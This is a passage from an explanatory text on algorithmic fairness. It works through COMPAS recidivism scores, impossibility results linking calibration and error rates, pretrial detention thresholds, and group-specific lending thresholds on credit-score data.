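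COMPAS therefore comes close to the weaker condition of equal outcome rates at each score. Converting its scores into calibrated probabilities would also require accurate outcome data. If the surplus reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset had the same distribution of scores as other reoffenders, the true reoffending rate at a score of 7 would be about 51%, not 60%.

In the same dataset, calibration within groups fails when the groups are women and men. Women with a high-risk label reoffended at a rate of 47.5%, compared with 61.2% for men with that label. A judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version of the score for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it.

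### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are linked by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of reoffenders whose scores reach the threshold is Np(1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, is these people's share of everyone at or above the threshold, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

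FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any score and any threshold. If two groups have equal positive predictive values but different base rates, at least one of their error rates must differ.

With base rates of 51% and 39%, the first factor is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If both groups had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%, the false positive rates would be 42% and 26%, a ratio of 1.63. The actual ratio in ProPublica's table is 1.91, which is the product of three ratios:

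- 1.63 from the base rates;
- 0.85 from the positive predictive values, because labels of medium or high risk were slightly more often correct for black defendants;
- 1.38 from the true positive rates, because 72% of black reoffenders reached the threshold and only 52% of white reoffenders did.

A court could equalize the false positive rates only by changing the false negative rates or the positive predictive values. Chouldechova calculated that if the positive predictive value for black defendants were fixed at the white value of 59%, equal false positive rates would require a false negative rate of about 70% for black defendants, up from 28%. She thought it might be better to let the positive predictive values differ, for example by using race-specific thresholds.

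Chouldechova also found that positive predictive values were similar for the two races at thresholds of 5 and above, but both error rates differed across the whole range of thresholds. Some critics had argued for a threshold of 8. She replied that published estimates treat a false negative as 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. If a false negative is k times as bad, a decision maker should act when the risk exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and 6% for a ratio of 15. Since 22% of defendants with the lowest score reoffended, a court that accepted the higher ratio would have to treat everyone as high risk. A ratio that large may suit mild measures such as extra supervision, but it is hard to defend for jail.

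If courts punish defendants rated high-risk more severely, unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. If a score of 5 or more added a year to a sentence, for example, ProPublica's error rates imply that black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Differences in criminal record explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of scoring 5 or more that white defendants had, and 1.7 times the odds after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

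### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without using a threshold. They proved that a score calibrated within groups can have equal averages across groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated within a group, the average score in that group equals its base rate p, because the share of people with the outcome at each score equals the score. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Then

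(1 − p)x + py = p,

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the factor p/(1 − p) differs between them, and the equation can hold for both only if 1 − y is zero. Then y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

For example, say 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffend, and a calibrated score averages 0.55 among reoffenders of both races. The score must then average 0.47 among black defendants who do not reoffend and 0.29 among white defendants who do not.

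The equation resembles Chouldechova's identity, but its terms are average scores, so no choice of threshold can change them. The result holds whether a person or an algorithm assigns the scores, with or without information about race. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score is almost calibrated within groups and almost balanced, either it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' base rates are almost equal.

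The theorem allows equal error rates in the decisions themselves. Elzayn and Goldin cite work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that a score calibrated within groups can be compatible with equal error rates if the decision maker equalizes them when turning scores into decisions.

### Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity

The theorem says that some condition must fail, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin calculated the total for any score that is calibrated overall, even if it is not calibrated within groups. With groups labelled 0 and 1, their identity is

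imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)].

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' average scores, taken separately among people with and without the outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' outcome rates at each score. Each weight is the share of the population with that outcome or score, multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is group 1's share of those people. Differences therefore count most where there are many people and both groups are well represented. MSE is the mean squared error, or Brier score. The term in brackets measures how much more common group 1 is among people with the outcome than among people without it.

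The proof first splits the covariance between outcome and group into miscalibration plus the covariance between score and group. It then splits the second term into imbalance plus a remainder. If D is the bracketed expression, the original covariance is Var(Y) × D and the remainder is Var(S) × D. Imbalance and miscalibration therefore sum to (Var(Y) − Var(S)) × D. For a calibrated score, Var(Y) − Var(S) is the mean squared error.

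Groups A and B from the earlier example have 1,000 people each and base rates of 41% and 59%. Group B therefore makes up 59% of the people with the outcome and 41% of the people without it, and the bracketed term is 0.18. The table compares three scores that are calibrated overall.

| Score | MSE | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, as before | 0.187 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.034 |
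| Each group's base rate | 0.242 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.250 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Giving everyone a score of 0.5 removes the imbalance but replaces it with a larger amount of miscalibration. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because improving the accuracy of a score that is calibrated overall always reduces the total of imbalance and miscalibration. But imbalance alone can increase. The most accurate score in the table has more imbalance than the least accurate one, so someone who cares only about balance would not consider the most accurate score fairer.

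Flores and colleagues published counts that allow the same calculation for the three COMPAS categories, once each label is replaced with the rearrest rate of everyone who received it. The mean squared error is 0.220 and the bracket is 0.127, which multiply to give a total of 0.028. About three fifths of this total is imbalance, which is what ProPublica complained about. The rest is miscalibration, because black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in every category. Some of the miscalibration may come from grouping ten scores into three labels.

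In experiments on the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin trained their own models to predict reoffending. Adding information about defendants improved accuracy and reduced total unfairness. Standard techniques for making models fairer tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase another, and to raise the total because they made the predictions less accurate. Penalizing imbalance more heavily reduced it but increased miscalibration by more.

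The identity adds signed differences, so an imbalance against one group can cancel miscalibration against the other, and the total can be zero even when the score has both problems. The link with accuracy also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Among models that predict a quantity such as income, a more accurate one can have a larger total.

### Lower bounds on the gaps in error rates

The average score among people without the outcome equals the false positive rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, because someone with a score of 0.3, for example, is classified as positive at every threshold up to 0.3, or 30% of the scale. Likewise, the average score among people with the outcome equals the average true positive rate.

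This turns the accounting identity into a lower bound. When a score is calibrated within groups, the whole total comes from imbalance. In the example, the total is 0.034 and the two weights add up to 0.242, so at least one of the gaps in average scores must be 0.14 or more. The false positive rates or the true positive rates must therefore differ by at least 14 percentage points at some threshold. The largest gap is 29 points.

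The bound does not show which threshold has the large gap, and the gaps at other thresholds could be zero or reversed. A reversal is impossible if the ratio of group B members to group A members rises with the score, an assumption called a monotone likelihood ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.4 at a score of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 2.5 at 0.8. Calibration within groups means that the same share of each group lacks the outcome at any given score, so the ratios are the same among people without the outcome. Group B's members without the outcome are therefore more concentrated at high scores than group A's, and B has the higher false positive rate at every threshold that selects some people but not all. The same argument shows that B has the higher true positive rate.

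COMPAS fits this pattern. Among people who were not rearrested in the data of Flores and colleagues, there were 0.9 black defendants for each white defendant in the low-risk category, 1.9 in the medium category and 3.5 in the high category. The ratio also rises across the categories among people who were rearrested. This pattern explains more of Chouldechova's result than her identity does, because she found gaps in both error rates and the identity requires a gap in only one.

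### Predictive parity after thresholding

Northpointe's defence relied on equal positive predictive values. As groups A and B showed, calibration within groups does not guarantee them, because the mix of scores above a threshold can differ between groups. The mix below the threshold can differ too, and COMPAS clearly fails the stricter form of predictive parity there. At a threshold of 8, the positive predictive values are 75% for black defendants and 73% for white defendants. Below the threshold, however, 44% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants were rearrested, partly because 42% of the black defendants below the threshold had medium scores, compared with 25% of the white defendants.

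Benger and Ligett found a way to restore the stricter form. Their starting point is that a group's base rate is an average of its outcome rates above and below the line:

base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR,

where FOR, the false omission rate, is the outcome rate among people who are not selected. For each group they work out every pair of PPV and FOR that some rule based on the score could achieve. Thresholds give the most informative pairs, if the rule may select people at the threshold score by lottery. Mixing in more random selection moves both values towards the base rate. The method then searches the pairs that both groups can achieve for the one with the lowest expected loss.

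In the example, a threshold of 0.8 in group B gives a PPV of 80% and an FOR of 38%. Group A can match both values if the decision maker randomly selects only 71 of its 200 people who score 0.8. This achieves predictive parity, but 129 people in A are not selected although they have the same score as everyone selected in B. The algorithm would search for a less wasteful pair.

For COMPAS, the most accurate rule with predictive parity selects all black defendants with scores of 5 or more. No threshold gives the same two predictive values for white defendants, although 6 comes closest, so the rule for them must be partly random. The loss of accuracy can be small. When Benger and Ligett predicted whether Californians had incomes above a fixed amount, with men and women as the groups, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. But a court would have to explain to a defendant why chance affected the decision.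 Error rates would still differ, although the method can be used to search for the rule that brings them closest together.

### Arrest as a measure of crime

All these calculations use rearrest as the outcome, but courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods, or bias in decisions to arrest, may lead police to arrest black people more often than white people who commit the same offence.

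To see how much this could matter, suppose police arrest 90% of black reoffenders and 75% of white reoffenders within two years, regardless of their scores, and never arrest anyone who has not reoffended. The table applies these invented rates to ProPublica's counts, with the threshold at 5.

| | Black, by arrests | White, by arrests | Black, by offences | White, by offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
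| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 57% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 70% | 79% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 41% | 15% |

At a score of 7, rearrest rates of 61% for black defendants and 60% for white defendants would correspond to reoffending rates of 68% and 80%. The score would be fair by Northpointe's standard as a prediction of arrest, but as a prediction of crime it would overstate the risk of black defendants relative to white ones. The difference in base rates would shrink from 12 percentage points to about 5, while the gap in false positive rates would widen. This would greatly weaken the defence that unequal error rates merely reflect unequal base rates.

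The bias could also run the other way, if police solved fewer of the crimes committed by black defendants. ProPublica's data cannot distinguish these two possibilities because they record only arrests. Flores and colleagues say that racial differences in rearrest reflect the behaviour of both defendants and the criminal justice system, and do not try to separate the two. Their evidence supports the claim that a given COMPAS score means roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. To extend that claim to crime, they would also need to know how often police arrest reoffenders of each race who have the same score.

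## Pretrial detention with one threshold or one for each race

A court that trusts a risk score still has to decide how high a defendant's risk must be to justify detention before trial, and whether to use the same threshold for every race. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked out which rules prevent the most violent crime for a given amount of detention, with and without requirements that races be treated equally in some respect. They used the Broward County data to estimate how much violent crime each requirement would add.

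### The optimal-threshold theorem

Let d be 1 if the court detains a defendant and 0 if it releases them, and let Y be 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. The "immediate utility" of a detention rule is

u = E[Yd] − cE[d],

where E is the average over all defendants. The first term is the share of defendants whom the court detains and who would otherwise have committed a violent crime. The second is the share it detains, multiplied by the cost c of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. If c is 0.25, society accepts detaining four people to prevent one violent crime.

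Now let p be the probability that a defendant with given characteristics would commit a violent crime. The utility can be rewritten as

u = E[d(p − c)].

Each detained person contributes p − c, which is positive only if p is greater than c, so the court does best by detaining only people whose risk is at least c. This rule does not depend on race, so the threshold is the same for all defendants. It is the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, with detention as the protective action.

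Demographic parity requires the court to detain the same share of each race. Whatever that share is, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group, which means setting a threshold for each group. The thresholds will almost always differ if the groups' distributions of risk differ.

Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to a separate threshold for each race. Suppose a court detains 100 people with a risk of 20% and releases 200 people of the same race with a risk of 60%. If it releases the 100 and detains the 200 instead, the false positive rate stays the same, because each set includes 80 people who would not commit a violent crime. But the court now prevents 120 crimes instead of 20, and it detains 100 more people. Utility, counted in crimes, rises by 100 − 100c, which is positive because c is less than 1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that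 some swap of this kind is possible whenever a rule detains lower-risk people and releases higher-risk people of the same race, so the best rule must use a threshold within each race.

The theorem also holds if the court fixes the number of detainees in advance, or if it allows false positive rates to differ by a small margin. The theorem assumes that risk varies continuously. With only a few possible scores, as in groups A and B, the court may also need a lottery among people at the threshold.

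Engineers can try to equalize error rates in other ways, for example by altering the training data or adding a penalty during training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared such methods by training 11,000 models, mostly on American census surveys. They took the most accurate model for each task and set group-specific thresholds on its score. At every level of inequality in error rates, this approach was at least as accurate as the other methods. Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether to equalize error rates, but their results suggest that a court with that aim could use group-specific thresholds, the simplest method.

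The case for a single threshold depends on c being the same for everyone, but c is higher for someone who cares for young children. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a difference in c could also justify race-specific thresholds, if detaining black defendants did more social harm than detaining white defendants. Immediate utility also leaves out long-term effects.

### The Broward County simulation

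Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 black and white defendants. The outcome was an arrest for a violent crime within two years, which they chose partly because arrests for serious crimes depend less on how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood. They trained their own model on everything in the data except race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did, scoring 0.75 on the usual measure of ranking compared with 0.73. Adding race did not improve the model.

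The simulated court detains 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. With a single threshold, it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, the rates are 32% and 14%. The table shows the effects of three equality requirements when the total number of detainees stays the same.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
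|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

In a group of 1,000 defendants, the detention rates imply that about 545 are black and 455 are white, so a single threshold detains about 218 black and 82 white defendants. Demographic parity changes these numbers to about 164 and 136. The court releases 54 black defendants whose risk is above the single threshold and detains 54 white defendants whose risk is below it. Those 54 white defendants make up 18% of the 300 detainees, which matches the reported 17% apart from rounding.

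The percentage increases in crime are easier to judge as numbers of people. Corbett-Davies and Goel give violent rearrest rates in the county of 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Together with the false positive rates, these imply that under a single threshold about 63 of the 1,000 people would be released and later arrested for a violent crime. Demographic parity would add about six, and equal false positive rates about four.

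By the same rough calculation, requiring equal false positive rates would put both rates at about 24%. Among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, about 35 fewer black defendants and about 40 more white defendants would be in jail. The requirement would therefore spread unnecessary detention more evenly between the races without reducing the total.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal false positive rates can harm both groups. They calculate that if the best threshold is 25%, equal rates require thresholds of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The article has these two numbers the other way round, which contradicts the rest of its argument.) White defendants with a risk of 20% would be in jail even though detaining them does more harm than it prevents. Black defendants with a risk of 28% would be free, and their victims would mostly be people in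 their own communities. But those communities would also have fewer members in jail, so the argument holds only if the 25% threshold already gives enough weight to the harm of detention.

A court can reduce the disparities while keeping one threshold for all races. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision so that mistakes do less harm. They also expect race-specific thresholds to face a serious constitutional challenge in the United States.

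### Infra-marginality

The gap between 32% and 14% is an example of infra-marginality, an idea Corbett-Davies and colleagues take from research on discrimination, including studies of police searches. A researcher who suspects officers of bias can observe how often their searches find something, but not how much suspicion the officers require before searching a driver.

Suppose officers search any driver with at least a 20% chance of carrying drugs, and they search 200 drivers from each of two groups. In the first group, 100 drivers have a 20% chance and 100 have a 60% chance, so the officers find drugs on 80 drivers, or 40%. In the second group, 150 have a 20% chance and 50 have a 60% chance, so they find drugs on 60, or 30%. The threshold is the same for both groups, but a researcher comparing these success rates might conclude that officers require less evidence to search the second group.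 To detect a difference in thresholds, the researcher would need to compare drivers at the margin, whom the officers only just decided to search. The overall success rate also includes drivers far above the threshold.

When an algorithm makes the decision, an auditor can read its thresholds directly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore find it odd that researchers judge algorithms by detention rates and false positive rates, which are poor substitutes for the thresholds.

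Infra-marginality can occur even when groups have the same base rate, so eliminating differences in base rates would not guarantee equal error rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk but different spreads, and a single threshold produced different detention and false positive rates. As a simpler example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a base rate of 30%. In the first group, half the people have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 40%. In the second, the risks are 10% and 50%. With a threshold of 45%, the court detains nobody in the first group and 500 people in the second, where the false positive rate is 36%.

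False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging minor drug offences that mostly involve black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the court releases them all. If the court previously detained 128 of 400 harmless black defendants, its false positive rate for black defendants was 32%. Adding 200 new harmless defendants lowers the rate to 21%, although the same 128 people are still detained.

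### Discrimination by withholding information

A court can also discriminate while using a calibrated score and a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a decision maker who wants to release every white defendant and sets the threshold for detention at 30%. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The decision maker uses criminal records to divide black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%.

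For example, with 1,000 defendants of each race, all the white defendants might score 20%, while 400 black defendants score 10%, 400 score 20% and 200 score 40%. The court detains the 200 who score 40% and no white defendants, even if some white defendants have equally serious records. The score is still calibrated within both groups, because 20% of white defendants reoffend, as do 20% of the black defendants who score 20%. An auditor who has only the scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the decision maker ignored useful information about white defendants or never had any, and would have to examine the data behind the scores to find out.

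The bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood does so to exclude a group, and this court uses the same technique to protect the group it favours. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organization had done this deliberately with risk scores, but careless design could have a similar effect. This is an important limit on their case for a single threshold, because such a threshold treats equally risky people alike only if the score makes good use of the information available about both groups.

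Withholding information can even make error rates equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk estimates for Broward County and made those for black defendants less informative by repeatedly grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them their average score. With the threshold fixed at 25%, more black defendants fell below it each time. Their false positive rate matched the white rate only when the measure of how well the scores ranked defendants by risk had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The black defendants who remained in detention were no longer the riskiest.

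In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues studied withholding information as an explicit way to achieve fairness. Their "generalized" false positive rate is the average score among people without the outcome, so it involves no threshold. Calibration within groups usually rules out equalizing both this average and the average score among people with the outcome across groups. Pleiss and colleagues therefore keep calibration and equalize only one of the two averages, or a single weighted combination of them.

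The algorithm by Pleiss and colleagues chooses people at random from the group with the lower error and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, but the group's error rises until it matches the other group's. They show that if nobody can improve the original scores, no method can keep the scores calibrated and match the two groups' errors at a lower level.

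Sometimes even this is impossible. Among people without the outcome, the average score is 0.32 in group A and 0.46 in group B. Replacing every score in A with A's base rate raises its average only to 0.41, which is still below B's. If a better model lowered B's average to 0.36, the algorithm could match the averages, but only by discarding the scores of almost half of group A. COMPAS has the same problem as the original example, because matching the average for black defendants would require scores for white defendants that are worse than giving them all the same number.

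When the method works, it raises both kinds of error in the group that loses information. On income data, equalizing the generalized false negative rates of men and women widened the gap in their generalized false positive rates. The method added little error only on a heart-disease dataset, where the weighted errors of middle-aged and older adults were already almost equal. Pleiss and colleagues doubt that people would accept a court or hospital discarding information at random, and they recommend collecting better data on the group with the higher error.

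### Equal error rates from a calibrated score

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated within groups, but they require equal error rates only in the final decisions. They then look for a score that gives equal error rates when the decision maker applies one particular threshold to everyone.

Groups A and B show how this can work with a threshold of 0.5. The original score gives false positive rates of 32% and 61%. To equalize them, the designer changes some scores:

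- In A, everyone who scores 0.8 keeps that score, as do 262 of the 300 people who score 0.5, chosen at random. The other 38 join the 500 people who score 0.2, and all 538 receive a new score of 0.22.
- In B, everyone who scores 0.8 keeps that score, but only 38 of the 300 people who score 0.5 do. The other 262 join the 200 people who score 0.2, and all 462 receive a new score of 0.37.

Each new score equals the outcome rate among the people who receive it, so the scores are still calibrated within groups. The false positive and false negative rates are now both 29% in each group. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not rule this out, because a decision depends only on which side of the threshold a score is on.

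Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions if, in each group, the outcome rate is at least the threshold among the people selected and below it among everyone else. In the example, the outcome rates are 63% in A and 78% in B among the people selected, and 22% and 37% among everyone else. A calibrated score can therefore produce the same decisions with any threshold above 37% and up to 63%. More informative data usually makes these conditions easier to meet.

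The method still treats equally risky people differently. Someone with an original score of 0.5 has an 87% chance of selection in group A and a 13% chance in group B, because the lottery that determines the final score depends on the group even though the threshold no longer does. A user who sees only the final scores has no reason to treat the groups differently, which is an advantage over publishing two thresholds. However, error rates may be unequal at other thresholds, and the merged scores are less informative about risk.

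Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS with a threshold of 0.54 and eliminated the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the score calibrated. They also simulated a lender that approves only people with at least about a 90% chance of paying their bills. Using the most accurate score, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Using their method, it approved 72.7% of both groups, and its loss rose by about 3%. Group-specific thresholds on the original score gave the same approval rates and the same loss, so keeping the score calibrated did not add to the lender's loss. When they left sensitive information out of the model, approval rates fell to 60.3% and 51.8%, and the lender's loss rose by 14%.

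### Group-specific thresholds when places are limited

The Broward simulation found a cost to public safety, but other programmes may lose less from group-specific thresholds. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested them in four settings where an agency can help only a fixed number of cases:

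- mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California;
- support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador;
- advice for teachers whose appeals for classroom funding on the website DonorsChoose might fail.

They set thresholds so that each group had the same true positive rate, and tested them on later data. Without this adjustment, the disparities were large. In Kansas, for example, the model identified white people in need at a rate about 50% higher than other people in need. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities and changed the positive predictive value by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

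The contrast with Broward County is partly due to the units used. In the rough calculation for 1,000 defendants, a single threshold gives a positive predictive value of about 35%. Demographic parity leaves six more violent reoffenders at liberty and six fewer among the 300 detainees, which lowers that value by about two percentage points. Equal false positive rates lower it by about one and a half. These reductions are larger than the ones Rodolfa and colleagues measured, but the difference is smaller than it seems when one result is reported as "9%" and the other as "negligible". A missed violent crime may also matter more than a missed offer of help.

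Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that little accuracy is lost because places are scarce. The programme in El Salvador selects 10,000 of about 300,000 students, so its threshold is high and many students on either side of it really are at risk. Replacing a student just above the threshold with one just below it therefore has little effect on accuracy. The researchers expect larger losses where places are less scarce, or where the model predicts much better for one group than for another.

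A capacity limit can also determine the threshold. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) chose a single threshold by weighting false negatives, false positives and the gap between groups' true positive rates. If that threshold selected more than 25% of people, they raised it until it met the limit. The limit determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 test configurations, including 80.1% of those that used COMPAS data. It did so in only about a third of configurations when false negatives had a low weight, but in all of them when the weight was high.

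Singh and colleagues rely on a weak comparison to conclude that strict fairness requirements are of little use when places are tightly limited. On the COMPAS data, their version of demographic parity selected only 8% of people, leaving most places empty, and their version of equalized odds identified no more reoffenders than a random draw. The Broward simulation achieved demographic parity while filling every place, with a much smaller loss in performance.

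Concern is more justified when a model has much more information about one group than another. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows that equal opportunity can then give most of the places to the group the model has the least information about, with no limit on the resulting loss.

Suppose a city has 100 places for gifted children and two schools, each with 1,000 pupils, 100 of them gifted. In the first school, the model identifies 100 pupils who each have a 90% chance of being gifted. It has no information about individual pupils in the second, so it gives each of them a 10% chance. To reach as many gifted children as possible, the city would give all 100 places to the pupils identified in the first school and reach 90 gifted children. Equal opportunity requires the city to reach the same share of gifted children in each school, so it must give 10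 places to the first school and 90 to the second, reaching only nine gifted children in each. If each school had 10,000 pupils but still only 100 gifted ones, the city would reach about two gifted children in total under equal opportunity.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two alternatives that limit the loss. For groups of equal size, proportional fairness maximizes the product of the numbers of gifted children reached in each group. "Achievable" equal opportunity compares the number reached in each group with the number the city could have reached by giving that group every place. With two groups of equal size, both rules reach at least half as many gifted children as the city could reach without any fairness requirement. In the example, each rule gives 50 places to each school and reaches 50 gifted children, 45 in the first and five in the second. If the city could learn as much about pupils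 in the second school as in the first, the same division would reach 90.

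## Credit scores under five lending rules

A lender can approve everyone who is likely enough to repay, rather than filling a fixed number of places, so its threshold depends on what it earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. When Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, they tested both on American credit scores and calculated how much profit a lender would give up under each.

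### The 2003 credit data

The scores came from research for the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). American credit records do not include race, so its staff matched a national sample of 301,536 records from the credit bureau TransUnion with personal details held by the Social Security Administration. The scores are TransUnion's own TransRisk scores, although Hardt and colleagues call them FICO scores, after a widely used brand. The scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk.

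A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The score predicts non-default, the favourable outcome, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

Average scores differed widely by race. When the Federal Reserve ranked everyone by score on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rank was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for black people. More than half of the black people in the sample were in the lowest fifth.

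Lenders commonly used 620 as the threshold for prime loans, and 82% of people at that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even at this rate. Such a lender loses 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much on a loan to someone who defaults as it earns on a loan to someone who does not.

These profits are hypothetical, because a borrower with a score of 620 had only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues instead counted a default on any of a borrower's accounts, because the higher rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds clearer.

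Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for loans assessed by its software. The software now applies a threshold to Fannie Mae's own estimate of risk. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicts that the change will have a negligible effect on the number of approvals.

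### Five ways to set the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues compared five lending rules, three of which require some form of equality between groups. Many sets of thresholds satisfy each of these three rules, and the lender chooses the most profitable set.

| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% of people of that race do not default | 100% |
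| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One score for each race, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two scores for each race, with a lottery between them, so that the same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One score for each race, so that the same share of all people qualifies | 69.8% |

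Demographic parity costs the lender 30% of the maximum profit and equal opportunity costs 7%. The groups default at different rates, so a lender that must approve the same share of each group has to refuse some profitable applicants, approve some unprofitable ones, or both. Equal opportunity costs less because it allows approval rates to differ when repayment rates differ. Equalized odds costs more than equal opportunity because the lender can no longer profit from more accurate predictions for some groups.

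Among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, and more likely to qualify under demographic parity. Within each race, the threshold for equal opportunity lay between the thresholds for maximum profit and demographic parity.

These comparisons use only race, score and outcome, and Hardt and colleagues prove that such data cannot show whether a score is discriminatory. They describe two imaginary scores. One combines an applicant's financial history with race, or with a stand-in for race such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which determines the chance of repayment whatever the applicant's race. Many people would object to the first score but accept the second. Yet Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that race, score and outcome are distributed identically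 in both cases, so any test that uses only these three gives both scores the same result.

### Why the profit-maximizing thresholds differ by race

If the score were calibrated within groups, the score at which 82% of people avoid default would be the same for every race. The four profit-maximizing thresholds would then be equal, as the optimal-threshold theorem implies, and the race-blind rule would earn the maximum profit. It earned 0.7% less, so repayment rates at a given score must have differed by race.

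The Federal Reserve found that black people had serious delinquencies more often than their credit scores implied: 65.9% had one on at least one account, compared with the 60.3% expected from the record of everyone with similar scores. For new accounts, the figures were 21.7% and 18.3%. Asian people and recent immigrants did better than their scores implied. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and estimates of local and personal income reduced the 5.6-point gap for black people only to 4.7 points. Loan terms and interest rates explained almost none of the differences between races, but the Federal Reserve had no data on individuals' wealth or employment.

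A lender that set thresholds by race to maximize profit would therefore require higher scores from black applicants than from white ones. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted calibration within groups to remove this incentive. American law generally prevents lenders from asking for an applicant's race, except for mortgages. But Hardt and colleagues point out that if an applicant's other data reveal race, a model can learn the same distinction, and a nominally race-blind rule becomes the maximum-profit rule.

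### Finding the thresholds on ROC curves

Without retraining the model, Hardt and colleagues find the thresholds from the groups' ROC curves, where a point's height is the true positive rate.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the groups' points must be at the same height on their ROC curves. If scores vary continuously, every curve passes through every height between 0 and 1, so the lender can pick any height and reach it with one fixed threshold for each group, without a lottery. The lender then looks for the most profitable height.

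Equalized odds requires the groups to be at the same point, but their curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. The lender can reach more points by assigning thresholds at random. If half of a group's applicants get a strict threshold and the other half get a lenient one, the group's error rates will be halfway between the rates at the two thresholds. By changing the proportions and the thresholds, the lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, where approval is purely random.

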